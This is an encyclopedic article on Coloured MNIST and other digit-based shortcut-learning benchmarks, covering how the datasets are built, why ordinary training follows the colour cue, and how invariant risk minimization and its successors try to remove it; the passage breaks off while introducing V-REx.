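# Coloured MNIST and other digit-based shortcut tasks

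## What is a digit-based shortcut task?

A digit-based shortcut task is an image-classification test for neural networks that uses handwritten digits. The shape of the digit determines the right answer, but the designer adds a second cue, which may be a colour, a patch, or another picture. The added cue predicts the answer well during training. At test time it no longer does, or it predicts the wrong answer, and the drop in accuracy shows how much the network relied on it. Researchers have used such tasks since at least 2017 to study shortcut learning, in which a network succeeds on its training data by using cues that do not hold elsewhere. Researchers were still building new tasks of this kind in October 2026.

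### MNIST

The digits come from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with one digit, 0 to 9, in the middle. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructs how MNIST was made in the early 1990s. The US standards agency NIST had released a training set written by Census Bureau employees and a harder test set written by high-school students. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges mixed the two groups of writers so that training and test images would be alike. A shortcut task deliberately makes training and test images differ again, in one respect that the designer chooses.

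MNIST takes little compute to use, because each image is only 784 numbers and small networks classify the digits well. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, reached 96% test accuracy with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. A version of LeNet-5, a 1990s network design, misclassifies about 0.8% of the test images. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, needed only four convolutional layers for digits, but for photographs of pets and faces they used an 18-layer network pretrained on the large photo collection ImageNet.

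MNIST is useful for studying shortcuts because its digits are easy to read. If a network that reads plain digits almost perfectly fails on coloured ones, the difficulty of the digits cannot be the reason. The images are also greyscale, so the designer can give a digit any colour without changing its shape. Many researchers nonetheless think the field has overused MNIST, and it has little left to offer as a test of digit recognition.

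### The common recipe

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a theoretical paper on why networks learn shortcuts, contains one of the simplest versions. The label is whether a digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The **core cue**, the part of the image that is supposed to determine the label, is the digit's shape. The **shortcut cue** is a 3 by 3 pixel patch in a corner. In training, 95% of the low digits and 5% of the high digits have the patch, so the rule "patch means low" is right 95% of the time. This percentage, which measures how often the shortcut cue agrees with the label, is the **correlation strength**. In the test set, half of each class has the patch, so the same rule is right only half the time. The paper's second version replaces the patch with colour (red or blue) and keeps the same percentages.

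Kim and colleagues put the general condition in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Write b(X) for the shortcut cue in an image X, and Y for the label. Then

I(b(X_train); Y) ≫ I(b(X_test); Y) ≈ 0.

The cue reveals a great deal about the label in training and next to nothing at test.

Both the label and the cue vary between tasks. The label can be a number instead of a class. In *Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026), the network must estimate the angle of a rotated "2". Each of four background colours has 600 training images, and in 450 of them the angle falls within a 45-degree range assigned to that colour. The cue can also belong to a single class. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) describes an experiment with a watermark on every training image of a 6 and on no other digit. Under the definitions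 in the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), that watermark is a "perfect" shortcut because it appears in every image of one class and in no other class. It would be "semi-perfect" if some of the 6s lacked it. The corner patch above is a "soft" shortcut because a few high digits also have it.

The two main kinds of test set are those that remove the agreement between cue and label, as the balanced patches do, and those that reverse it. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), for example, red low digits outnumber green ones 8 to 2 in training, but green ones outnumber red 9 to 1 at test. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) uses both kinds, plus a test set that keeps the training correlation, for a task that pairs low digits with thin strokes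 and high digits with thick ones.

The choice between removing and reversing the cue affects how to interpret a score. With two classes and the cue removed, a score of 50% could mean that the network followed the cue or that it learned nothing, and its training accuracy can show which. A score well below 50% with the cue reversed is stronger evidence that the network followed the cue, because guessing would score about 50%.

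### Why plant a cue instead of finding one

Photographs also contain shortcuts. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that learns cows from pictures taken in green pastures and then fails on cows standing on a beach. Measuring that failure properly takes many pictures of cows on beaches, and few exist. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem with frogs and swamps: someone must either collect the rare images or generate them, and both are expensive. Standard benchmarks do not help much because, as Kim and colleagues point out, their makers usually took care to give training and test images the same distribution, whereas a shortcut experiment needs the distributions to differ.

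A planted cue mostly removes these problems. The designer knows each image's correct label and the value of its cue, so there is no dispute about whether an error was a shortcut error. A short program recolours all 70,000 images, and can do so again with one number changed while the digits, the network and the training procedure stay the same. The networks are small, so repeating this many times takes little compute.

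This control even lets the designer swap the two cues. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on coloured digits in which colour and digit agreed 99% of the time, then tested them with the agreement removed. Networks trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% for networks trained on randomly coloured digits. When the task was to name the colour, with the digit as the potential shortcut, accuracy stayed at 99.97%. Nam and colleagues conclude that a correlated extra cue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core cue. Found photographs would rarely allow such a clean comparison.

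The obvious drawback of digit-based tasks is their lack of realism. Bahng and colleagues openly accepted this, using digits for the experiments that needed control and running separate ones on photographs and video.

### The basic terms, on ten digits

Suppose the training set consists of the ten images below. Low digits are mostly green and high digits are mostly red. The last two columns show how two imaginary classifiers do. The first uses only colour and outputs "low" for green and "high" for red. The second uses only shape, but mistakes the 3 for an 8 and the 9 for a 4.

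| Digit | Label | Colour | Colour and label | Colour-only classifier | Shape-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | low | green | aligned | right | right |
| 1 | low | green | aligned | right | right |
| 2 | low | green | aligned | right | right |
| 3 | low | green | aligned | right | wrong |
| 4 | low | red | conflicting | wrong | right |
| 5 | high | red | aligned | right | right |
| 6 | high | red | aligned | right | right |
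| 7 | high | green | conflicting | wrong | right |
| 8 | high | red | aligned | right | right |
| 9 | high | red | aligned | right | wrong |

An image is **aligned** if its shortcut cue agrees with its label, so that the shortcut alone gives the right answer, and **conflicting** if the cue disagrees. Here eight images are aligned and two, the red 4 and the green 7, are conflicting, so the correlation strength is 80%.

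Ordinary training goes by the name of **empirical risk minimization**, or ERM. It looks for the network parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training images as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ measures how wrong the network's output is for image xᵢ with label yᵢ. Every image has the same weight. The conflicting images therefore make up a fifth of the total here, and at a correlation strength of 99% they would make up a hundredth. Nothing in the formula distinguishes shape from colour.

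Average accuracy does not distinguish the two classifiers in the table either, since both get eight out of ten images right. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, group images by their combination of label and cue, and measure accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The ten digits fall into four groups: four low green images, one low red, four high red and one high green. The colour-only classifier gets both of the one-image groups wrong, so its **worst-group accuracy** is 0%. The shape-only classifier makes one mistake in each of the four-image groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 75%.

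Real networks show smaller gaps than this made-up example, but the gaps are still large. Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training on bird photographs, with the background as the shortcut, gave 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% on the worst group. Researchers also use worst-group accuracy to choose training settings. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), which includes coloured digits among its tests, selects the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out validation data.

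In an **unbiased test set**, the shortcut cue carries no information about the label. Nam and colleagues build one by including the same number of images for every combination of label and cue, so overall accuracy equals the plain average of the group accuracies. If the group scores from the table held on such a set (ten images are far too few to know), the colour-only classifier would score 50% and the shape-only one 87.5%. An unbiased test set still contains some aligned images. With ten digits and ten colours, one image in ten is aligned, so a classifier that uses only colour scores 10%. Nam and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on the conflicting images alone, where the same classifier would score 0%.

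The last term, **environment**, is used by Arjovsky and colleagues for a batch of data collected under its own conditions, such as a place, a time or a measuring device. In digit tasks, each environment has its own correlation strength. The ten images above could be one environment, and a second batch with nine aligned images out of ten could be another. Both contain a mixture of groups, in different proportions. A method that is given each image's environment can detect that the link between colour and label changes from 80% to 90% while the link between shape and label stays the same. Ordinary training pools the batches, which discards this information.

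### Early versions

In 2017 Ross and colleagues made Decoy MNIST, which adds a grey square to a corner of each image. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Their small network's accuracy fell from 96% on plain digits to 55% on Decoy MNIST.

Kim and colleagues followed in December 2018 with a ten-colour version. They assigned each digit a distinct mean colour, then coloured each training image's digit with a random draw from a normal distribution around that mean. For each test image, they picked one of the ten means at random, regardless of the digit, and drew the colour in the same way. Colour is therefore almost enough to identify the digit in training but is unrelated to it at test.

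A smaller variance in the normal distribution makes the cue stronger. Kim and colleagues used a separate network for each of seven variances, from 0.02 to 0.05 in steps of 0.005. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as variances of this size suggest, the standard deviation ranges from about 0.14 to 0.22. The mean colours for the digits 1 (teal) and 3 (a greenish blue) are only about 0.23 apart on that scale, so their samples overlap even when the cue is strongest.

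Colour variance changes the shortcut in a different way from the percentages used so far. Kim and colleagues never gave a training digit another digit's mean colour. A larger variance makes the digits' colours overlap, whereas a lower correlation strength adds images whose colour is clearly wrong. Results at "strong" settings of the two are therefore not directly comparable.

To see what the networks had learned, Kim and colleagues recoloured the test digits around one mean colour at a time. The ordinarily trained network tended to predict the digit that had that colour in training, and it confused the colours of 1 and 3. They also trained and tested a network on greyscale copies of the images, which removes most of the colour cue and barely changes the shapes. Their correction method, which penalises the network for keeping colour information, performed about as well as greyscale conversion,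 and slightly better in most settings.

### The three main tasks

The best-known designs date from 2019 and 2020. Arjovsky and colleagues made Coloured MNIST, and Bahng and colleagues made Biased MNIST. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) stacked MNIST digits above photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures of objects and animals. In the resulting **domino image**, both the digit and the photograph predict the label. Here the digit is the easy cue rather than the harder one, and the task tests whether the network learns anything from the photograph.

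| | Coloured MNIST | Biased MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR domino images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2 (low or high digit) | 10 (the digits) | 2 (0 with a car, or 1 with a truck) |
| Where the shortcut cue sits | Colour of the digit, red or green | Colour of the background, one of ten | The half of the image that holds the digit |
| What sets its strength | How often colour disagrees with the label: 20% and 10% in the two training environments | The probability ρ that an image gets its digit's own colour: 0.99 to 0.999 in training | Fixed: the digit always predicts the label, the photograph almost always |
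| Noisy labels | Yes, 25% flipped on purpose | No | No added noise |
| What the test set does | Reverses the cue: colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time | Removes the cue: colour is independent of the digit (ρ = 0.1) | Randomises one half at a time |

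## Why does ordinary training fail on Coloured MNIST?

Ordinary training fails on Coloured MNIST mainly because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately arranged this by making a quarter of the labels wrong. A network that minimises its training error should therefore use colour, and it then does badly on a test set that reverses the link between colour and label. The task is simple enough to work out the best training solution by hand and compare it with what networks learn.

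### How the dataset is built

Arjovsky and colleagues turn each MNIST image into a Coloured MNIST image in three steps.

1. They give the image a preliminary label, which is low for the digits 0 to 4 and high for 5 to 9.
2. They flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the network must predict.
3. They choose the colour from the final label. Low normally means green and high normally means red, but they swap the colour with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

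Of 100 handwritten 3s in the first training environment, about 75 keep the label "low", and about 60 of these are green and 15 red. The other 25 or so are wrongly labelled "high", and about 20 of these are red and 5 green. The training data doesn't indicate which labels are wrong.

Whether an image is aligned or conflicting depends on its final label. A red 3 with the label "high" is aligned, even though a 3 is usually neither red nor labelled "high".

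*When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) describes a version with 25,000 images in each training environment, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Each image has a red and a green channel. The digit appears in one and the other is empty, so a coloured image contains exactly the information in the greyscale digit plus one bit for the colour. The version in *GRIT* (2025) also has two training sets of 25,000 digits. It sets aside another 10,000 for validation and uses the 10,000 official MNIST test digits only for the final evaluation. Because the split comes before the colouring, no handwritten digit appears in two sets with different colours.

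### What each number does

The label noise limits how well any classifier can do from shape alone. The flips are random, so the shape of a 3 doesn't show whether its label is wrong. A classifier that recognizes every digit correctly therefore gets only 75% of the labels right in every environment.

Noise also makes reading mistakes cheaper. Suppose a classifier puts a fraction a of the digits in the correct group, low or high, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the flips. Its expected accuracy is then

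0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.25 + 0.5a.

Each percentage point of misread digits costs only half a point of accuracy, because a misread digit sometimes happens to have a flipped label.

The colour-swap probabilities determine the accuracy of a classifier that looks only at colour. It gets 80% in the first training environment and 90% in the second. Ordinary training pools these two equally sized environments, so the classifier's overall accuracy is 85%.

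| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Both together | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only, with perfect reading | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

At test, the swap probability is 0.9, so the colour rule scores 10%, which is 65 points below the shape rule. With a swap probability of 0.5, colour would not have predicted the label at all, and the colour rule would have scored 50%, which is 25 points below the shape rule.

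Colour predicts the label better than shape in both training environments, with error rates of 10% and 20% compared with 25% for shape. Giving one environment more weight therefore cannot make shape the better predictor, because the pooled colour error would still be between 10% and 20%.

### The best training solution, worked out by hand

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the task to two bits. They replace the image with one bit for the digit's group and one for its colour, which leaves out the problem of reading handwriting. Write the label as Y, which is +1 for high and −1 for low with equal probability. The two bits are

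X₁ = Y · Rad(α) (the digit: +1 for high, −1 for low),

X₂ = Y · Rad(β) (the colour: +1 for red, −1 for green).

Here Rad(δ) is a random variable that equals −1 with probability δ and +1 otherwise. So α is how often the digit disagrees with the label, and β is how often the colour does. In Coloured MNIST, α is 0.25 in every environment, while β is 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 at test.

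This version draws the label first and then the digit, whereas the real dataset starts with the digit. The probabilities are the same if low and high digits are equally common, which is nearly true of MNIST.

For ordinary training, the two environments merge into one with β = 0.15. Take a low digit in red. If the label is high, the digit is wrong (probability 0.25) and the colour is right (0.85). If the label is low, the digit is right (0.75) and the colour is wrong (0.15). Since the two labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

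P(high | low digit, red) = (0.25 × 0.85) / (0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.15) = 0.2125 / 0.325 ≈ 0.654.

So the best guess for a low red digit is "high". The same calculation covers the other three cases.

| Digit | Colour | Share of training images | Probability that the label is high | Best prediction under squared error | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Red | 33.75% | 0.944 | 0.889 | high |
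| High | Green | 16.25% | 0.346 | −0.308 | low |
| Low | Red | 16.25% | 0.654 | 0.308 | high |
| Low | Green | 33.75% | 0.056 | −0.889 | low |

The fifth column shows the ordinary-training solution that Kamath and colleagues report. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average value of Y, which is twice the probability in the fourth column minus one. The prediction's sign always matches the colour. The digit affects only the confidence, which is high when the two bits agree and low when they disagree.

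One can see why by writing the prediction as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "high" divided by the probability of "low":

log-odds = X₁ · ln((1 − α)/α) + X₂ · ln((1 − β)/β) ≈ 1.10 X₁ + 1.73 X₂.

Training gives the larger weight to the cue with the lower error rate, so the model's prediction follows that cue whenever the two disagree. When α is 0.25, that cue is colour if its pooled error is below 0.25.

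This solution has the lowest training loss, but it gives the wrong label 90% of the time at test. Using half the squared error as the loss, Kamath and colleagues put its test loss at 0.985. Always predicting zero, regardless of the image, would give a lower loss of 0.5, and the best prediction from the digit alone would give 0.375.

### What trained networks do

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and averaged the results over ten runs. For comparison, they trained a network on greyscale copies of the images, so it could not use colour.

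| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Colour-only rule (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape-only rule with perfect reading (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

The ordinarily trained network does far worse than guessing at test, so it must be following colour on most images. Access to colour, one extra bit of information, lowers its accuracy by 56 points compared with the greyscale network. The greyscale network scores almost the same in training and at test. By the formula above, its score of 73.0% means it puts about 96% of test digits in the correct group. Nearly all its errors come from flipped labels, which no network could predict from shape. IRM, the correction method that the task was designed to demonstrate, reached 66.9%.

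*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) reports 10.9% test accuracy after training on the first environment alone and 10.1% after training on the second alone. Robust training, which minimises the loss in whichever training environment is worse, gave 15.2%. This is consistent with a proof by Arjovsky and colleagues that, under standard conditions, the solutions of robust training are also stationary points of a weighted average of the environments' losses. No weighting of these two environments makes shape a better predictor than colour, as calculated above.

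A network that follows colour can still learn about shape. In the two-bit solution the digit has a weight of 1.10, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They studied a two-layer convolutional network whose input contains the two cues and a patch of random noise. For a version with linear activations and enough data, they proved that ordinary training strengthens the network's response to both cues, and that the response to the shortcut cue grows more at every step than the response to the other cue if the shortcut has the lower average error. The theorem covers a much simpler network than the ones in the table, but its main example uses the same error rates.

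*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) plotted the features of a network trained on the images themselves, using t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, here in two dimensions. The features formed two separate clusters, one for each colour, and the paper concludes that the network relies "almost exclusively" on colour. The plot is good evidence that colour dominates, but each cluster may still contain some information about shape. According to Chen and colleagues, some should remain, which they use to explain why other researchers have had success with keeping a trained network's features and retraining only its final classifier on unbiased data.

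### Why the test score is 17.1% instead of 10%

A network that followed colour on every image would score about 10% at test. The ordinarily trained networks scored 17.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across runs, so variation between runs does not explain the difference. This result is consistent with Arjovsky and colleagues' statement that the network classifies "mainly based on color", rather than entirely.

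The two rules give different answers only on low red digits and high green digits. These make up 70% of the test set, because the test colours are mostly swapped. On these images shape is right far more often than colour: images where only the digit matches the label are 67.5% of the test set, and images where only the colour does are 2.5%. If a network follows shape on a fraction q of these images and colour on the rest, its test accuracy is

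0.10 + 0.65q.

A score of 17.1% gives q ≈ 0.11, so under this simple model the network follows colour on about eight out of nine images where the two cues disagree.

The network's training score suggests why it follows shape at all, even though colour is always the better guess. No rule that uses only the digit's group and its colour can be expected to exceed 85% on the training data. Knowing the exact digit would not help, because the flips are equally likely for all ten. With 50,000 training images, random variation in the 85% figure is only about 0.2 points, but the network scored 87.4%, or about 1,200 more correct images than the colour rule. It must have fitted some individual images by using details of the handwriting that happen to go with their labels.

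This kind of memorising probably also raises the test score. To fit a training image whose colour conflicts with its label, the network has to use pixel details to override the colour, and similar details in a test image can make it do the same there. Predictions for low red and high green digits are the easiest to flip, because the best prediction for them is only 65% confident. Overriding the colour is usually a mistake on training images the network has not memorised, but it is usually correct on test images, so even occasional overrides add several points to the test score.

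The results in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* fit this explanation. Its ordinarily trained networks scored 84.9% in training, with no sign of memorising, and 10.5% at test, both within half a point of the colour-only rule. Two sets of runs are not enough to prove the cause, but they show that the exact score depends on the training setup as well as the dataset. An experiment that varied only the length of training would be a better test of the cause. Koyama and Yamaguchi got 17.2% with a larger network, but this is the accuracy in the worst of several environments with randomly chosen colour-swap rates, so the close match with 17.1% may be a coincidence.

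### Colour is an effect of the noisy label

The digit determines a preliminary label, random flips turn this into the final label, and the final label determines the colour. Because the colour depends on the label after the flips, it contains information about them that the digit does not.

For example, when the two training environments are pooled, a green 3 has the wrong label about 6% of the time and a red 3 about 65% of the time. A network can therefore use colour to predict which labels are likely to be wrong, which lets it exceed the 75% limit.

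If the designers had instead chosen the colour from the preliminary label, before flipping it, colour would agree with the final label only 67.5% of the time in training, given the same swap probabilities (0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25). Shape would be the better predictor, at 75%. Colour would add nothing for a network that could already recognise the digit, because the label flips would be independent of both digit and colour. The best training solution would then ignore colour, even though the amount of label noise would be unchanged.

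Arjovsky and colleagues explain that when the inputs include both causes and effects of the label, ordinary regression uses the effects too, because they contain extra information about the noise in the label. This helps only while the process that produces the effects stays the same. In Coloured MNIST, the environments differ only in the last step, which assigns the colour. The probability that a low digit has the label "high" is always 25%, but the probability that a red digit has that label falls from 80% and 90% in the two training environments to 10% at test. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore call only the link between digit and label invariant.

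Ordinary training pools the environments, so it cannot use this difference. The pooled probabilities also don't determine the causal order, because a model in which the label produces both the digit and the colour gives the same probabilities, as the two-bit version shows.

### Does the failure show simplicity bias?

Even a learner with unlimited data and no preference for simple features would follow colour on Coloured MNIST, because that minimises the training error. The calculation by hand does not depend on how hard either cue is to learn. People often explain shortcut learning by simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature. Colour is certainly simpler than shape here, since a network only has to detect which channel contains the digit, but the result on Coloured MNIST does not by itself show that simplicity matters.

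Arjovsky and colleagues say that they built the label to correlate more strongly with colour than with the digit, so any method that only minimises training error will tend to use colour. A dialogue at the end of their paper suggests why they wanted label noise. One character points out that if some classifier can get every label right, the best invariant classifier makes no errors in any environment, so it makes sense to look for zero training error. Flipping a quarter of the labels rules out such a classifier for Coloured MNIST.

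If ordinary training favours the more accurate feature, it should follow the digit when the digit predicts the label better than colour does, and in the two-bit model it does. Kamath and colleagues also consider a digit error of 0.1 with colour errors of 0.2 and 0.25, which they chose because IRMv1, the practical form of IRM, goes wrong there. With these errors, the ordinary-training solution follows the digit for all four combinations of digit and colour, and colour changes only the prediction's confidence.

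A text classification experiment in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) suggests the same is true of real networks. The experiment increases the label noise step by step while keeping the shortcut the same. As the noise grows, ordinary training shifts from the core cue to the shortcut, and accuracy collapses on test data where the shortcut is reversed.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) separate the two explanations in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In the first, the shortcut and the intended cue each predict the label only partly, so the most accurate classifier has to use the shortcut. They cite Arjovsky and colleagues as an example. In the second, both cues predict the label fully and the trained classifier relies on the simpler one, as in the domino images of Shah and colleagues.

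Evidence of simplicity bias requires a task where shape predicts the label at least as well as colour and the network relies on colour anyway. The ten-colour digits of Nam and colleagues nearly meet this requirement. Their labels are clean, so shape is the better predictor, yet the networks still relied heavily on colour.

Ordinary training may fail for reasons other than the simplicity of colour. Nagarajan and colleagues built a task of telling low digits from high ones, with clean labels and colour added as a single number. Shape is simple in this task, in the sense that a linear classifier can use it to separate the two groups perfectly. They used a max-margin classifier, which separates the groups with the widest possible gap, and tested it with every colour reversed. Its accuracy fell steadily as the correlation between colour and label in training rose from 50% to 100%. They attribute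 such failures to the geometry of the training data and to how gradient descent behaves when one combination of label and colour is much more common than another.

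## When does invariant risk minimization remove the colour cue?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) removes most of the colour cue on the original Coloured MNIST, where it raises test accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9%. It can do this because colour is more reliable in one training environment than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. When researchers changed how the environments differ or how the colour arises, IRM often did little better than ordinary training, and in one worked example its practical version does worse than ordinary training.

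### The objective

IRM treats a network as two parts. A representation Φ turns the image into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Write Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e. Arjovsky and colleagues then state the problem as

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ),

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w.

The first line is ordinary training. The second restricts it to features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, the two usual losses, this means that images with the same feature value must have the same average label in every environment where that value occurs.

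The two-bit version of Coloured MNIST shows what the condition rules out. The table gives the best prediction under squared error, where high is coded as +1 and low as −1.

| What the representation keeps | Example | Best prediction, 20% of colours swapped | Best prediction, 10% swapped | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The digit's group | High digit | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| The colour | Red | 0.6 | 0.8 | No |
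| Both | Low digit in red | 0.14 | 0.5 | No |
| Whether digit and colour agree | They agree | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Nothing | Any image | 0 | 0 | Yes |

For a classifier that uses colour, the best output for red is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, so no single classifier of this kind is best in both. Kamath and colleagues checked every possible grouping of the four combinations of digit and colour, and only the three marked "yes" allow one classifier to be best in both environments. Two of these always predict zero. The third uses the digit alone and has a lower loss, so IRM selects it.

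Kamath and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, any two different colour-swap rates leave the same options as 10% and 20%. Even 10% and 11% would be enough in principle, although a gap that small would be hard to detect in a real dataset.

### IRMv1, the practical form

Solving this problem directly is hard, because checking the condition for one candidate Φ means training a new classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore simplify it. They let Φ output the prediction itself, as a single number, and fix the classifier as multiplication by w = 1. Their practical method, IRMv1, is

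minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The derivative measures whether scaling all predictions up or down slightly would lower an environment's loss. If it is zero in every environment, no such rescaling would lower the loss in any of them. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

When the two environments are pooled, the best predictor that uses only colour outputs 0.7 for red and −0.7 for green. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative is 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.07 in the first environment, where the predictor is overconfident, and 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.07 in the second, where it is underconfident. These derivatives cancel in ordinary training, but IRMv1 squares them before adding them, so they no longer cancel.

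The penalty needs a large weight, λ, to have much effect. The ordinary-training solution from the previous section uses both bits, and its derivatives are only about ±0.042. The penalty uses their squares, which are so small that λ must exceed about 87 before the digit-only predictor has the lower total loss. Kamath and colleagues follow the original settings in their experiments, keeping λ at 1 for the first 50 to 250 training steps and then raising it to between 100 and 1,000,000.

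A more obvious penalty would be the distance between w and each environment's own best classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues rejected this because it behaves badly near the right answer. As a network's use of the unstable feature shrinks towards zero, the best classifier compensates by multiplying that feature by an ever larger number, so the distance grows and then suddenly drops at exactly zero, whereas the penalty based on the derivative changes smoothly.

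Checking only for rescaling is a weaker test than the original condition. Arjovsky and colleagues knew this and left open whether some non-invariant predictors could pass the weaker test and still have a low loss.

### The result on Coloured MNIST

IRM reached 70.8 ± 0.9% accuracy in training and 66.9 ± 2.5% at test, averaged over ten runs. The greyscale network reached 73.0% at test. Under the simple model used earlier, 66.9% means the network follows shape on about seven in eight of the images where shape and colour disagree, up from one in nine with ordinary training.

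Some reliance on colour therefore remains. For each environment, Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the share of images labelled "high" at each value of the network's output. The curves would coincide for a perfectly invariant network. IRM's curves are much closer together than those from ordinary training, but they separate at extreme outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect this is because few images have such outputs, which makes small differences between environments hard to estimate. The weaker test may also contribute, since one derivative per environment cannot detect errors that cancel across different outputs.

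*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses a harsher test of the remaining reliance on colour, estimating the error rate under the worst change in how colours are assigned. The estimates were about 95% for ordinary training, 90% for a form of robust training and 65% for IRM. IRM made the network much less dependent on colour, but the network was still less accurate than guessing in the worst case.

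The theory also does not guarantee IRM's original success on Coloured MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds the stable features in certain linear problems, but their proof requires the number of environments to grow with the number of input dimensions. Kamath and colleagues add that the theorem does not cover even the two-bit task, because flipping a label is not the same as adding independent noise to it.

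### A case where the practical form does worse than ordinary training

Kamath and colleagues found predictors that pass the weaker test while still using colour. Their example uses the error rates from the previous section, 10% for the digit and 20% and 25% for colour, so the digit is the better cue. The colour error is 90% at test time, as in the original task.

The comparison covers ordinary training, exact IRM and "linear" IRM, which is the limit of IRMv1 as λ goes to infinity. The loss is half the squared error.

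| | Output, high digit in red | Output, high digit in green | Loss, 20% environment | Loss, 25% environment | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Exact IRM ignores colour and has the same loss in every environment. Linear IRM depends on colour more than ordinary training does, and has the highest test loss of the three methods.

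This solution passes even though its outputs differ from the true averages in the 20% environment. The average label there is 0.946 for a high digit in red and 0.385 for a high digit in green. The solution outputs 0.956 and 0.294, which is slightly too high for red and clearly too low for green. Exact IRM rejects it because a classifier that could adjust the two values separately would change both. Multiplying both values by a single number moves them together, so scaling up would help the green digits and hurt the red ones. The two effects are equal because the error on red digits is smaller, but there are nearly three times as many of them and their outputs are larger. The same cancellation happens in the 25% environment and at every other colour error rate.

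Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, worked out when such solutions exist. Write the predictor as w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, where X₁ is the digit and X₂ the colour, and let a = 1 − 2α, where α is the digit's error rate. Setting the derivative to zero in two environments with different colour error rates, and subtracting one equation from the other, gives

w₂(2a·w₁ − 1) = 0.

Either the colour weight w₂ is zero, as intended, or w₁ = 1/(2a). In the second case, the original equations give w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)), which is real and nonzero only if a² > 1/2. For a digit error rate α below one half, this means α < 0.1464.

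Coloured MNIST has a digit error rate of 0.25, well above this threshold. The heavy label noise that leads ordinary training to rely on colour therefore also removes the misleading solutions from linear IRM. A benchmark with 10% label noise could have made IRMv1 look less effective at first. Cross-entropy also allows misleading solutions, but only at digit error rates below about 0.077.

Adding more environments does not necessarily help. With a digit error of 0.1, linear IRM gives the same bad solution for any number of environments whose colour error rates are all below 0.28. Increasing the penalty weight λ moves IRMv1 smoothly from the ordinary-training solution towards the linear IRM solution and increases its reliance on colour.

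The example proves that IRMv1 can fail to find an invariant predictor, but it doesn't reproduce the collapse in accuracy that made Coloured MNIST well known. Both IRM solutions and the ordinary-training solution follow the digit in every case, so all three would classify 90% of the test images correctly and differ only in their confidence.

### Successors that compare other quantities

Several later methods also compare environments, but on different quantities. *GRIT* tests two of them, V-REx and Fishr, alongside IRMv1 on digits with the original colour-swap and label-flip rates.

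Risk extrapolation, which David Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalizes differences between the training environments' losses. Its variance form, V-REx, adds λ times the variance of these losses to the ordinary loss. On Coloured MNIST, a colour-only classifier has unequal losses in the two training environments and a shape-only classifier has equal ones, so the penalty discourages the use of colour.

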